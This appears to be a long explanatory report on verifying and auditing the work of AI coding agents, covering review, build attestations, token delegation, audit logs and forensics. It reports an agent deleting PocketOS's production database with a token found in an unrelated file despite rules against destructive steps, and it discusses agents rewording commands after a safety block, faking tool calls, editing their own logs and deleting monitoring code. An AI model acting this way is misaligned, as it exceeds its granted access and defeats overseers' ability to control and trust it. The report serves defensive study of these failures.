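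The main weakness of model review is that the reviewing model may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code. The healthcare platform's reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, although the operator could also consult models from other companies on difficult decisions. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises the same concern but can't test it, because its data don't show which models were involved or which defects were real.

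*CyberDual* (2026) offers a partial measurement, comparing reviewers with one another instead of with the author. AI attackers planted security flaws in real software, and AI reviewers tried to catch them. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 15% of the attacks overall and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 12%. To see how far two reviewers miss the same attacks, the study used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if their verdicts agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. If the reviewers miss shares p and q of the attacks, and kappa is κ, the share that both miss is

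P(both miss) = pq + κ(p + q − 2pq)/2

If two reviewers with the overall miss rates of 15% and 12% made their mistakes independently, both would miss 1.8% of attacks. For one type of attack, the two Claude models had a kappa of 0.69, which would raise that share to about 10%. The second reviewer would then catch only about a third of what the first one missed. For another type, kappa was at most 0.24 for any pair of reviewers, including one from OpenAI, so both would miss up to 4.6%. These figures are only illustrative, because the miss rates for each type of attack may differ from the overall ones. But they suggest that two models from one family can miss many of the same faults of some types and far fewer of others.

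Reviewers also missed attacks for reasons a team can fix. For the type with the high kappa, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks when it only read the code and 94% when it also ran code. Across the whole study, fewer than 3% of attacks got past every reviewer.

Planted attacks are faults in code, but the deletion job's code had no faults. A model from another company might have accepted the login test too, because neither the request nor the job's code mentions customers who order by telephone.

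## Is the running code the approved code, and on whose authority does it act?

The colleague approved one version of the deletion job's source code. Some hours later, a separate build server assembled the program that deleted the customers. Such a program normally matches the approved code, but her approval can't show that this one did. To check, an investigator has to trace the change through a commit, a build and a release, and can lose track of it at any of these steps.

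The commit may carry the engineer's name, because Git copies the author's name from a setting on her machine. The build then usually downloads other people's libraries, which never appeared in the pull request. If the build fetches a newer version of the library that the job uses to calculate dates, the meaning of "two years ago" could change even though every line the colleague read stays the same. A service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, often starts the release and later runs the job. The database log would then show an account such as "nightly-jobs" instead of the engineer or the agent.

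### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest, like the one that ties a test record to a version of the code, is the output of a cryptographic hash function. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. Finding a second file that matches a given digest by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing digests. Git identifies each commit by a digest that also covers the previous commit's identifier, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing the identifiers of all later ones.

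To show where a file came from, which a digest can't do, its maker can add a digital signature. The maker produces the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this file. If the agent can use the engineer's key on her laptop, the agent's commits will carry her valid signature.

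An attestation is a signed statement that a given step produced a given artefact from given inputs. The documentation for DevGuard, a software-security tool, compares it to a letter in an envelope. The envelope holds the message, a label for its format and one or more signatures. The message usually follows a format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the message identifies the artefact purely by its digest, a hash of its contents, and the file name is optional. The attestation therefore still matches a file that has been renamed, but not a different file given the original name.

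### One release, field by field

The claims in the message also need a format. The usual one for builds comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines for protecting software against tampering between source code and user. An attestation for the release containing the deletion job might look like this, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator learns |
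|---|---|---|
| subject | nightly-jobs.tar, digest 9f2c… | Which file the statement concerns |
| buildType | The company's standard build, version 1 | How to interpret the build's inputs |
| externalParameters | Repository "mailorder/jobs", branch "main" | What whoever started the build asked for |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 7b41…; date library 2.4, digest c08e… | Which source and which outside code went in |
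| builder.id | The code host's own build machines | Which platform ran the build and recorded it |
| metadata | Run 5512, 18:04 to 18:09 | Which run to look up in the build logs |
| byproducts | Digest of the build log | Whether a saved log is the original |

To use it, the company computes the digest of the file on the live server and finds the attestation with the same digest. It verifies the signature and confirms that it accepts this signer for this build platform, since a stranger can also produce a valid signature. It checks that the repository and branch are the expected ones. Then it compares the commit in the attestation with the one the colleague approved. (Merging can create a new commit with a new identifier, in which case the company also needs a record of the merge.)

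This procedure would expose a program built from code other than the approved code. SLSA's example is The Great Suspender, a browser extension that an attacker published without building it from its supposed source. The procedure is weaker for outside libraries because SLSA requires only "best effort" in listing them, even at the highest of its three build levels. A library missing from the list may still have been part of the build.

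The in-toto framework can check a whole sequence of steps, including the build. The company signs a "layout", which lists the expected steps and who may perform each, and every step leaves a signed record called a "link". According to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*, the verifier checks that the layout is valid and hasn't expired, that an authorised party signed each link, and that every required step took place. It also checks the artefacts passed between steps. If someone swapped the file between the build and release steps, the digest going into the release would differ from the one that came out of the build.

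### A true record of a bad build

A valid attestation shows that the holder of the signing key vouched that this build platform made this file from this source with these parameters. If the platform and the key are trustworthy, the claim is probably true. The attestation doesn't show that the source is correct or harmless, or that anyone understood it, and SLSA explicitly excludes code quality. The deletion job could pass every check above and still contain the mistake, because the mistake was in the approved code.

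The claim also depends heavily on the platform. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of programming libraries, and the infection spread to more than 170 packages. The malicious TanStack files had valid attestations that correctly named the repository, workflow and build platform, because the attackers had got their own code to run inside the legitimate release process, where it could reach the credential used for signing (SLSA, 2026).

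Several reports described these as attestations of Build Level 3, SLSA's highest build level. SLSA disputes this and puts the packages at Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and authenticated records. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build can't contaminate another or reach the signing key. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the distinction matters because the attack relied on the lack of both protections. Level 3 still requires trusting someone. On GitHub, developers currently reach it by using a shared build workflow, which transfers trust from each developer to whoever controls the workflow.

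Another party can provide independent evidence by rebuilding the program from the same source on its own machines and comparing the digests, provided the build gives identical output each time. In this case, both runs that published malicious packages had also ended with the status "failure", which was a simpler warning sign.

SLSA has separate levels for how source code is produced. The highest, described in SLSA's *Source*, requires two "trusted persons", who must be human, to agree to each change. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. For the deletion job, her colleague's approval is enough if the engineer counts as the uploader, but a second person must also review the code if the agent does. A team that gives its agent a separate account may therefore need more reviewers than one whose agent commits under a developer's name, which discourages teams from labelling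 the agent's work honestly.

An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates libraries, from review only if no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent probably does not meet the spirit of this condition, because anyone who can supply text that it reads may influence what it does.

### Marking what an agent wrote

Agents can mark their commits in several ways. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the most common, a "Co-authored-by" trailer, which is a line below the commit message that names the agent. Less often, the agent appears as the author. Some agents add a further trailer such as "Generated by: Claude", and others leave no mark.

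These marks are optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor, another coding agent, lets them switch it off. Three consecutive releases of Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed the default for naming GitHub's Copilot as co-author. A rise or fall in marked commits can therefore reflect a software update rather than a change in who writes the code.

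Usually nobody can tell how many agent commits lack a mark, because the total number of agent commits is unknown. The total is known for the mathematics project in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), where language models translated a proof from complexity theory into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Model sessions generated all 2,778 commits, but only 788 of them (28.4%) named an agent, 464 through the author's account and 324 through a trailer. The other 1,990 carried only a person's account name. Early sessions had used whatever Git credentials they found on the developers' machines, which made most of the record wrong without anyone needing to hide anything. The team set up agent accounts and trailers later. The percentage is a poor guide to other projects, since it depends on when this team changed its settings.

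In one study, software recognised agent commits by their content with limited accuracy. Horikawa and colleagues took 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, removed the marks that identified agent commits, and tested whether detectors could tell them from human ones. The best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. But only about 6% of recent commits were marked as an agent's, and at that rate no more than 33.2% of the commits a detector flagged had carried the mark.

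The low share follows from Bayes' rule. Before the detector runs, the odds that a commit is an agent's are 0.059 to 0.941, or about 0.063. Among flagged commits they are 0.332 to 0.668, or about 0.50. A flag thus multiplies the odds by eight, which is strong evidence, but not strong enough to overcome such low starting odds. (Some of the apparent false alarms may be real agent commits that never had a mark, so the detector may be better than it looks.)

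The detectors relied mostly on long commit messages and the size of the change, not on the code itself. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one, so a developer who rewrites the message removes much of the evidence. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first but can't replace a record made at the time of the commit.

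Disputes can be hard to settle without such a record. In one case, the maintainer of a media player closed a pull request of 8,770 added lines as likely AI-generated. The contributor reported using AI only for autocompletion, and the available evidence doesn't establish who was right.

### The Linux kernel's rule

Every contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents to add this line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

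The Linux kernel's policy also says contributors should disclose AI use in an "Assisted-by" line. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, after which the developer Sasha Levin promised to write it down but not to enforce it. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

The line originally named the agent and the model version. In July, the patch *coding-assistants* by the developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. The kernel's documentation maintainer signed off on the patch. Brauner may be right about routine review, where the code matters more than the tool. But if one model version turns out to make a particular mistake, its name is the quickest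 way for an investigator to find other code that may contain the same mistake.

A mark would be even more useful if it pointed to the session that produced the commit. Some developers do this informally by saving their chat histories beside the code. A tool can instead put the session's identifier in a commit trailer, so that a reader can trace a line of code to its commit and then to the trajectory. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied student projects whose rules required recorded agent sessions and a trailer naming the specification for each change. To estimate how complete the record was, the study computed the share of agent commits made within two hours of a recorded session. This can reveal missing sessions, but a commit may fall within two hours of an unrelated session.

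### Acting for someone else

Commit marks concern who wrote the code, while a live system checks whether a request comes with valid permission. Programs usually show this permission with a token, a string that serves as a temporary or permanent pass. The system accepts the common "bearer" type of token from anyone who presents it, much as a cinema accepts a ticket.

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's token. The agent then has all of the token's permissions, and the logs record its actions as that person's. Giving the agent a separate account distinguishes its actions from the person's and lets the company withdraw the agent's access without locking the person out. But if several people use the same agent account, the log may not show which of them the agent was acting for.

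Both arrangements need limits. A token's scope determines what it permits, such as reading customer records but not deleting them, and its expiry determines how long it works. A token that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to anyone who finds it in a file the next day.

A token can also name both the engineer and the agent. OAuth, the system behind "Log in with…" buttons, lets users grant a program limited access without giving it their password. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, added a procedure called token exchange (RFC 8693). The agent's software sends an authorisation server one token representing the engineer and another representing the agent. If the server's policy allows this agent to act for her, the server returns a new token, which might contain these entries.

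| Entry | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The engineer | The person whose authority the agent uses |
| act | Coding agent 17 | The party acting now |
| aud | The trial database | The system that should accept the token |
| scope | Read customer records | What the token permits |
| exp | 14:15, for a token issued at 14:00 | When it stops working |

The standard calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, where the new token names only the engineer and the database can't tell her from the agent. If the agent hands work to a subagent, the "act" entry can list the earlier actors, which helps an investigator reconstruct the chain. But the standard requires systems to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so a subagent is limited only if the server gives it a narrower token.

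Such a token would show that the engineer's authority covered this type of action, but not that she wanted this particular action. It would have protected the telephone customers only if the company had also restricted the nightly job's own service account.

Token exchange is older than coding agents and leaves many decisions to each company, such as how an agent first obtains an identity. A 2025 proposal to the IETF would let users approve a named agent when they grant access, but it was an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

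In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of its work on agent identity and authorization. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Comments were due by 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, has a project page called *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI".) By mid-November, the page had a summary of the comments and a collection of resources. The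 centre was still taking comments and had not yet published a draft project description, so companies can't expect finished guidance soon.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the deletion about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

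The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, the company's trial copy. It encountered a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a token for this in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent's single request deleted the database within nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

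The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered all the data. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid. The system treated the request like one from any other program.

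The two men disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each had complete power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a stake, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. Judging by their descriptions, Crane seems partly right. Railway's ordinary tokens could be restricted to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab mentions none that permitted only changes to domains. A token restricted to the staging environment should still have prevented the loss.

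Hardly any of the checks in the pipeline could have applied, because the agent deleted the data without changing the product's code. There was no commit to mark, no pull request to review, and no build to attest. A company with excellent tests, careful reviewers and SLSA's highest levels for source and build could have lost its database the same way. The only technical check left was Railway's check of the token, which passed.

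The agent did have instructions. Crane says that the project's rules, like Cursor's own, told it not to take destructive steps unless asked. He argues that such text is only advice to the model and that the systems receiving the requests have to enforce the limits. The incident supports him on this point, whatever the agent's reasons. (It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but an explanation composed afterwards is weak evidence of the cause.)

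Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. The delay can confuse people, but being able to undo a mistake is worth that. One customer kept repeating the delete command and reported on Railway's support forum that deletion was broken, because the volume was still listed during the waiting period (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

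Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a newer Railway service that uses OAuth. Users choose which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk. He adds that the service offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, because the restriction covers only what the agent does through that service. Even if PocketOS had given its agent a separate identity and a narrow, short-lived token for staging, the agent could still have found the old token in the unrelated file and used it.

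## What records let an outsider reconstruct what the agent did?

Permissions and short-lived tokens will not prevent every harmful action, so someone will sometimes have to reconstruct what happened. This may be an outsider, such as an external auditor, an insurer or a customer's lawyer. Unlike the engineer, who can fill gaps in a log from memory, an outsider must rely on the records alone and has some reason to doubt the company that supplies them.

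Suppose that after the loss of its 4,100 customers, the mail-order company bans anyone from deleting customer records without prior approval from the head of customer service. A few weeks later, an agent deletes 12 accounts directly from the live database, and an auditor wants to know whether the company followed its rule.

### Five things an audit needs

Nian and colleagues list five properties a record must have before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They argue that a record can lack any one of these properties and still have the other four.

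| Property | Measure | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability: what happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each | The log shows that the agent called the database, but not which command it sent |
| Lifecycle coverage: in what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, and the amount of activity missing | The log omits that a safety check blocked the first attempt and the agent tried again with a reworded command |
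| Policy checkability: did it comply? | Share of the company's rules that the record can settle | The log doesn't mark which data are personal, so nobody can check a rule against sending personal data outside the company |
| Responsibility attribution: who was responsible? | Share of actions that an auditor can trace back to whoever started them | The log names the subagent that ran the command, but not the agent or person that gave it the task |
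| Evidence integrity: can anyone trust the record? | A scale from 0 (anyone can edit it unnoticed) to 3 (digitally signed) | The log is complete, but any administrator can change it |

Some properties need two measures because a log can score well on one and still leave out much of what an auditor needs. If an agent takes ten relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, the log covers 100% of them. But if every entry preserves only two of the eight fields an auditor needs, the log's fidelity is 25%. Similarly, a log that covers nine of a run's ten phases may have missed one step or a thousand, depending on the length of the missing phase.

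A system counts as auditable if it reaches a minimum on the main measures for all five properties, so excellent signatures can't make up for missing actions. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the minimums. The properties also overlap more than the table suggests. For example, a log without approvals is missing a phase of the run, so it usually can't show whether approval rules were followed.

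The scheme covers only rules that a program can check. A rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer is too vague, as is the question of whether "no login" was a reasonable reading of "inactive".

Nian and colleagues believe that most current agents do not keep trustworthy records, but their evidence is indirect. Their scanner reported 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, and they reason that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep them. That may be true, but the scanner did not examine the records themselves. In a scan of another project, a later version of the scanner classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, so the 617 may also include many false alarms.

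### One missing field

The auditor finds two entries in the company's log. The head of customer service approved a request at 14:02, and the agent deleted 12 accounts at 14:10. To check the rule, the auditor needs to know who approved what, what the agent deleted, and when each happened. The log contains all of this except what the head of customer service approved.

No analysis of this log can show whether the head of customer service approved the deletion of those 12 accounts or a new design for the newsletter. The company followed its rule in the first case and broke it in the second, but the log entries would be exactly the same.

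Nian and colleagues call this kind of verdict undecidable. They state as a general proposition that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the log can't show whether anyone kept or broke the rule, however many entries it has.

They concede that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from the definition of a decidable rule. It is still useful when a company designs its log. The company can write down its rules, list the fields that each one needs, and compare the list with the log's format before the agent does anything. If the format supports 13 of 20 rules, the company knows in advance that seven will be uncheckable. (Evidence outside the log may still settle a case. The head of customer service might remember what she approved, or have an e-mail about it.)

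A missing entry causes a similar problem. If the log contains no approval, nobody may have approved the deletion, or the system may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest marking the start and end of every phase. At a minimum, the harness should write "no approval requested" instead of leaving a blank.

### A usable record of one tool call

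For the deletion of the 12 accounts, a record that answers the auditor's likely questions might contain these entries.

| Field | Invented entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Digest of the full text sent to the model, with the location of a stored copy | What information the model had |
| Versions | The exact model that replied; harness 2.3 | Which system made the choice |
| Request | Call 88: delete accounts 20417 to 20428 | What the agent tried to do |
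| Permission decision | Approved at 14:02 by a person, for call 88 only | Whether anyone allowed this action, and on what basis |
| Authorising person | Head of customer service, at the engineer's request | Who can answer for the decision |
| Result | "12 rows deleted", returned at 14:10 | What the agent learned about the outcome |
| Effect | Entry 7731 in the database's own log: 12 accounts deleted | Whether the action really happened |

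The input has to be the text the harness actually sent, after any trimming, and not just the saved conversation.

The permission entry must show whether a person made the decision or it was automatic. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user reviews approval requests by default, but OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* also has a setting for automatic review, so an auditor couldn't tell from the word "approved" alone whether a person had approved the request.

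Result and effect need separate fields because an agent's request may fail. Khan and K S found that 40 of the 3,548 file edits requested in their 45 sessions (1.1%) never succeeded. A tool that logged edits when they were requested would have shown all 40 as done. A dropped connection can also give the agent an error even though the database completes the deletion. Only the database's own log can show whether the 12 accounts were deleted.

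### What current tools record by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets programs report their activity in a common format. Each operation, such as a call to a database, produces a record called a span, and the spans of one task together form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the fields for calls to language models and their tools.

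As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions required a span for a tool call to name the type of operation, and recommended adding the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The call's arguments and result were opt-in, as were the messages sent to the model. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and may be sensitive. The span had no field for an approval, the person who gave it, or whether the action took effect.

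The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that they now have their own repository. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. An auditor comparing logs from different months may therefore find the same information under two field names.

Claude Code and Codex can both export their activity through OpenTelemetry, and their exports cover some of what the conventions leave out. This is what each provides with capture of sensitive content turned off.

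| | OpenTelemetry's conventions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to the company's own systems | Depends on the product | Off | Off |
| Text of the user's prompt | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Permission decision, once export is on | No field in the tool span | Accepted or rejected, with the source of the decision | Approved, denied or aborted, with the source of the decision |
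| Result of a tool call, once export is on | Type of error, if there was one | Success or failure | Success or failure, with an excerpt of the output |

The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic and from *Claude Code*, a guide by the monitoring company Last9. For Codex, *OpenTelemetry events*, by the developer vishnu-oai, describes the default settings, and *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the events.

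A company can get much closer to the full record by changing Claude Code's settings. Separate switches record prompts, tool details and tool content, and the security company Panther describes another that saves the full body of every request and reply, including the input the model received. According to Anthropic, traces that include tool output still omit it for calls that ended in an error and, by default, cut off long outputs at 60 KB.

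Records can also fail to show who authorised a task. In Anthropic's Claude Tag service, people in a shared channel give Claude tasks by tagging it. Claude then works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to identify who tagged it. The company would have to match the session with the channel's messages.

Khan and K S point out that Copilot, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all save session logs. But those logs are incomplete, each product has its own format, and the formats change without notice. In Khan and K S's study, the logs were on the developer's workstation, where an outsider can't easily get them and an agent with broad file access might be able to edit them.

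### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain lets an auditor detect later changes to a log. For each new entry, the logging program takes the digest of the entry before it, adds the new text, and computes a digest of the two together:

d₂ = H(d₁ followed by entry 2)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and d₁ and d₂ are the digests of the first two entries. Suppose the head of customer service had refused the request to delete the 12 accounts. The log might then look like this, with invented digests shortened to four characters.

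| Entry | Text | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01 Agent asks to delete 12 accounts | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | 14:02 Head of customer service refuses | 5c1e | a83b |
| 3 | 14:10 Agent deletes 12 accounts | a83b | 27f0 |

Someone now changes "refuses" to "approves". When the auditor recomputes the digest of entry 2, the result is 91d4 instead of a83b, which exposes the change. The forger could replace a83b with 91d4, but entry 3 would still contain a83b as its previous digest. If the forger updates that too, the digest of entry 3 no longer matches 27f0.

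In a chain of three entries, the forger can replace that last digest too, and the whole log will be consistent again. The auditor will notice only if someone has kept a copy of 27f0 where the forger couldn't change it. The auditor could also use that copy to detect that someone had cut off the end of the log. Without it, entries 1 and 2 would look like a complete log in which the agent asked, received a refusal and stopped.

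Khan and K S altered one entry in the middle of a hash chain of 42,398 entries from their real sessions, and the check detected the change. Checking the whole chain took only 0.34 seconds, but a forger with access to the file could recompute the later digests about as quickly. Nian and colleagues therefore rank a plain hash chain at level 2 of their scale and a signed record at level 3, because a forger can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

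Neither method can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent deletes the accounts through a connection that the harness doesn't monitor, entry 3 is never written, and the first two entries still form a valid chain. The methods also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the agent writes "Head of customer service approves" at 14:02, the chain will preserve the false approval. Signing the log later doesn't help because, as Nian and colleagues note, a signature can't show that the record was accurate or unchanged before it was signed.

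### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts show that this is a practical concern. The remedy is to have something other than the agent write the record, and to send each entry immediately to a system where the agent's account can't change or delete it.

The settings that control the log need the same protection. Anthropic says a settings file in a code repository can't start Claude Code's export or redirect it, but can turn off a type of record unless an administrator has locked that setting centrally. Since coding agents edit files in repositories, an agent could in principle turn off such records for its later sessions. The export can also fail by accident, for instance when a script that supplies the login details breaks, so the company needs an alert when records stop arriving.

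Even a well-protected log of tool calls can be incomplete, and the best check is a second record from another source. The database keeps its own log of deletions, which doesn't depend on the harness, and an auditor can check each deletion in it against the tool calls in the agent's log. If the database deleted 12 accounts and the agent's log contains no matching call, either something else deleted them or the agent's log has a gap. This works only if no single person or program can edit both logs.

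The original deletion job would have failed this comparison for an innocent reason, because its deletions were never tool calls. Claude Code can pass a trace identifier to commands it runs, so programs that support this can add their activity to the same trace. But a scheduler that starts the job hours later wouldn't have that identifier, so the auditor would still need the deployment record.

Linking one agent session to another can be just as hard. Khan and K S looked for cases in which an agent read a file that another session had last changed, and found 24 pairs of sessions connected in this way. A simple rule that links sessions starting within ten minutes of each other's end found only six of those pairs. The median gap between writing a file and reading it in the later session was 8.8 days. (They matched files by location and not by content, so some of the links may be spurious.)

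If most of the log is lost, an auditor may still learn something from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text. With groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent's identity removed, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly. At best, the signal can show which agent wrote the text, but not whether anyone approved the deletion.

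### Time, storage and secrets

Recording a tool call properly takes very little time compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to reply. Nian and colleagues used a gate called Aegis, which intercepts each call, checks it against the company's rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds.

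Khan and K S's sessions averaged 457 tool calls each. At 8.3 milliseconds per call, the gate would add about four seconds to a session. Its false alarms would probably be more disruptive than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate it would interrupt such a session five or six times. Nian and colleagues developed Aegis, and nobody has yet independently replicated its delay and false-alarm figures.

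These records also seem to need little storage. Khan and K S's system, Soei, turned 76.1 MB of transcripts into a 15.2 MB hash-chained ledger, 20% of the original size. At that rate, 100 developers would produce less than 4 GB a year.

But the ledger is small largely because it omits the prompts, messages, commands and outputs. It records that an agent edited a file at a certain time and later ran a test. It could help an auditor establish the order of events, but it couldn't show what the engineer asked for or what the model read before it equated activity with logins. The 20% figure therefore covers only a record of actions, and a company that also wants the text has to keep the transcripts.

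Saving the full input for every model call could take far more space than saving only the final transcript, because the harness resends the history each time. If each of n turns adds the same amount of text and the harness never trims anything, the saved inputs total (n + 1)/2 times the size of the final transcript, or 229 times for 457 turns. A harness can avoid most of this duplication by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces went into each call.

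The more serious problem with keeping the text is that it can contain secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 16 of the 45 sessions, across 1,326 records. Only 44 of these records were prompts from the developer. Another 654 were messages from the agent, and 628 were arguments to tools, so the agent had repeated secrets in its own text and passed them into commands. Some matches may be harmless, but 208 were high-confidence matches for real token formats, with five distinct tokens among them.

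A central archive of transcripts could thus hold many of the company's credentials. The agent at PocketOS needed only one stray token, and agents that could search the archive might find many.

Before storing anything, Soei discards all but approved fields, searches those for patterns typical of credentials, and replaces file paths with digests. Khan and K S found no credential-like strings in the resulting ledger, which is unsurprising given how little text it contains. But if the omitted text later turns out to matter, nobody can recover it from the ledger.

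For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes of data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing text such as prompts separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then see that a tool call took place and how long it took, but only an auditor can open the prompt. The April 2026 version still listed a common way to write these references as future work.

Separate storage also helps when a customer asks the company to erase her data. Deleting her name from a hash-chained entry breaks the chain, but if the entry contains only a digest of the text, the company can erase the text and leave the chain intact. The digest should include a random value, stored and erased with the text, because otherwise anyone could test likely names against it. Nian and colleagues mention several techniques of this kind but say they have not established which preserve enough detail for an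 audit.

### How long to keep them

A complete record is useless if the company deletes it before anyone notices the harm. The telephone customers might have complained within days, but a customer who orders one hamper every Christmas could be deleted in January and not find out until December. If the company kept its agent transcripts for 90 days, the transcript showing why she was deleted would have been gone since April.

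Khan and K S calculated what a monitoring tool would miss if it looked back only 24 hours or loaded only the first 2 MiB of each transcript. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted longer than a day, and one lasted about 43 days. The size limit would have excluded 48.1% of the data, because six very long transcripts contained so much of it. Developers' memories are probably also least reliable for long sessions.

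The retention period should therefore depend on how long the harm could stay hidden, and it can differ between records. The law may also set a minimum. The small ledger of actions contains little sensitive text, so the company could keep it for years. It could delete the full text of routine sessions after a few months, but keep the text longer when an agent changed customer data or wrote code that does. For the mail-order company, that would mean well over a year. If a session produced a nightly deletion job, the company should probably keep the session's text for as long as the job runs.

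## How can anyone find out why the agent did it?

A complete record of the session behind the deletion job would show an auditor everything the agent read and wrote, in order. The auditor might still not know why the agent took "inactive" to mean "no login". The record could fit several causes, such as the definition in the old newsletter script or the trimming of the page about telephone orders, so the auditor has to do more than read it.

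### Four kinds of answer

| Answer to "why?" | In the deletion job | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The input that prompted the action | The newsletter script defined "inactive" as "no login" | The text sent to the model, and new runs with parts of it changed |
| The reasoning the model wrote | "There is a last-login date, so I'll use that" | The chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it acts |
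| The computation inside the model | Something in the network linked activity to logins | Measurements of the model's internal state |
| The training that disposed it to act so | Many training examples treated the two as the same | Training data, and models trained without part of it |

All four can be true of the same action, but different people need different ones. An engineer repairing the job mostly needs the input, because she can correct a script or reword a request the same day. A court is more likely to ask what the company told the agent to do and what anyone could have foreseen. The input, the written reasoning and any evidence that the supplier knew of a tendency in the model can help answer that. A map of the model's internal computation probably wouldn't help the court much. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to keep using needs to know whether it would do something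 similar elsewhere, which depends on the disposition it got from training.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", explains why a safety decision depends on the reason for an action as well as the action itself. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough, but if the model meant to escape monitoring, it would get around the filter. The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent.

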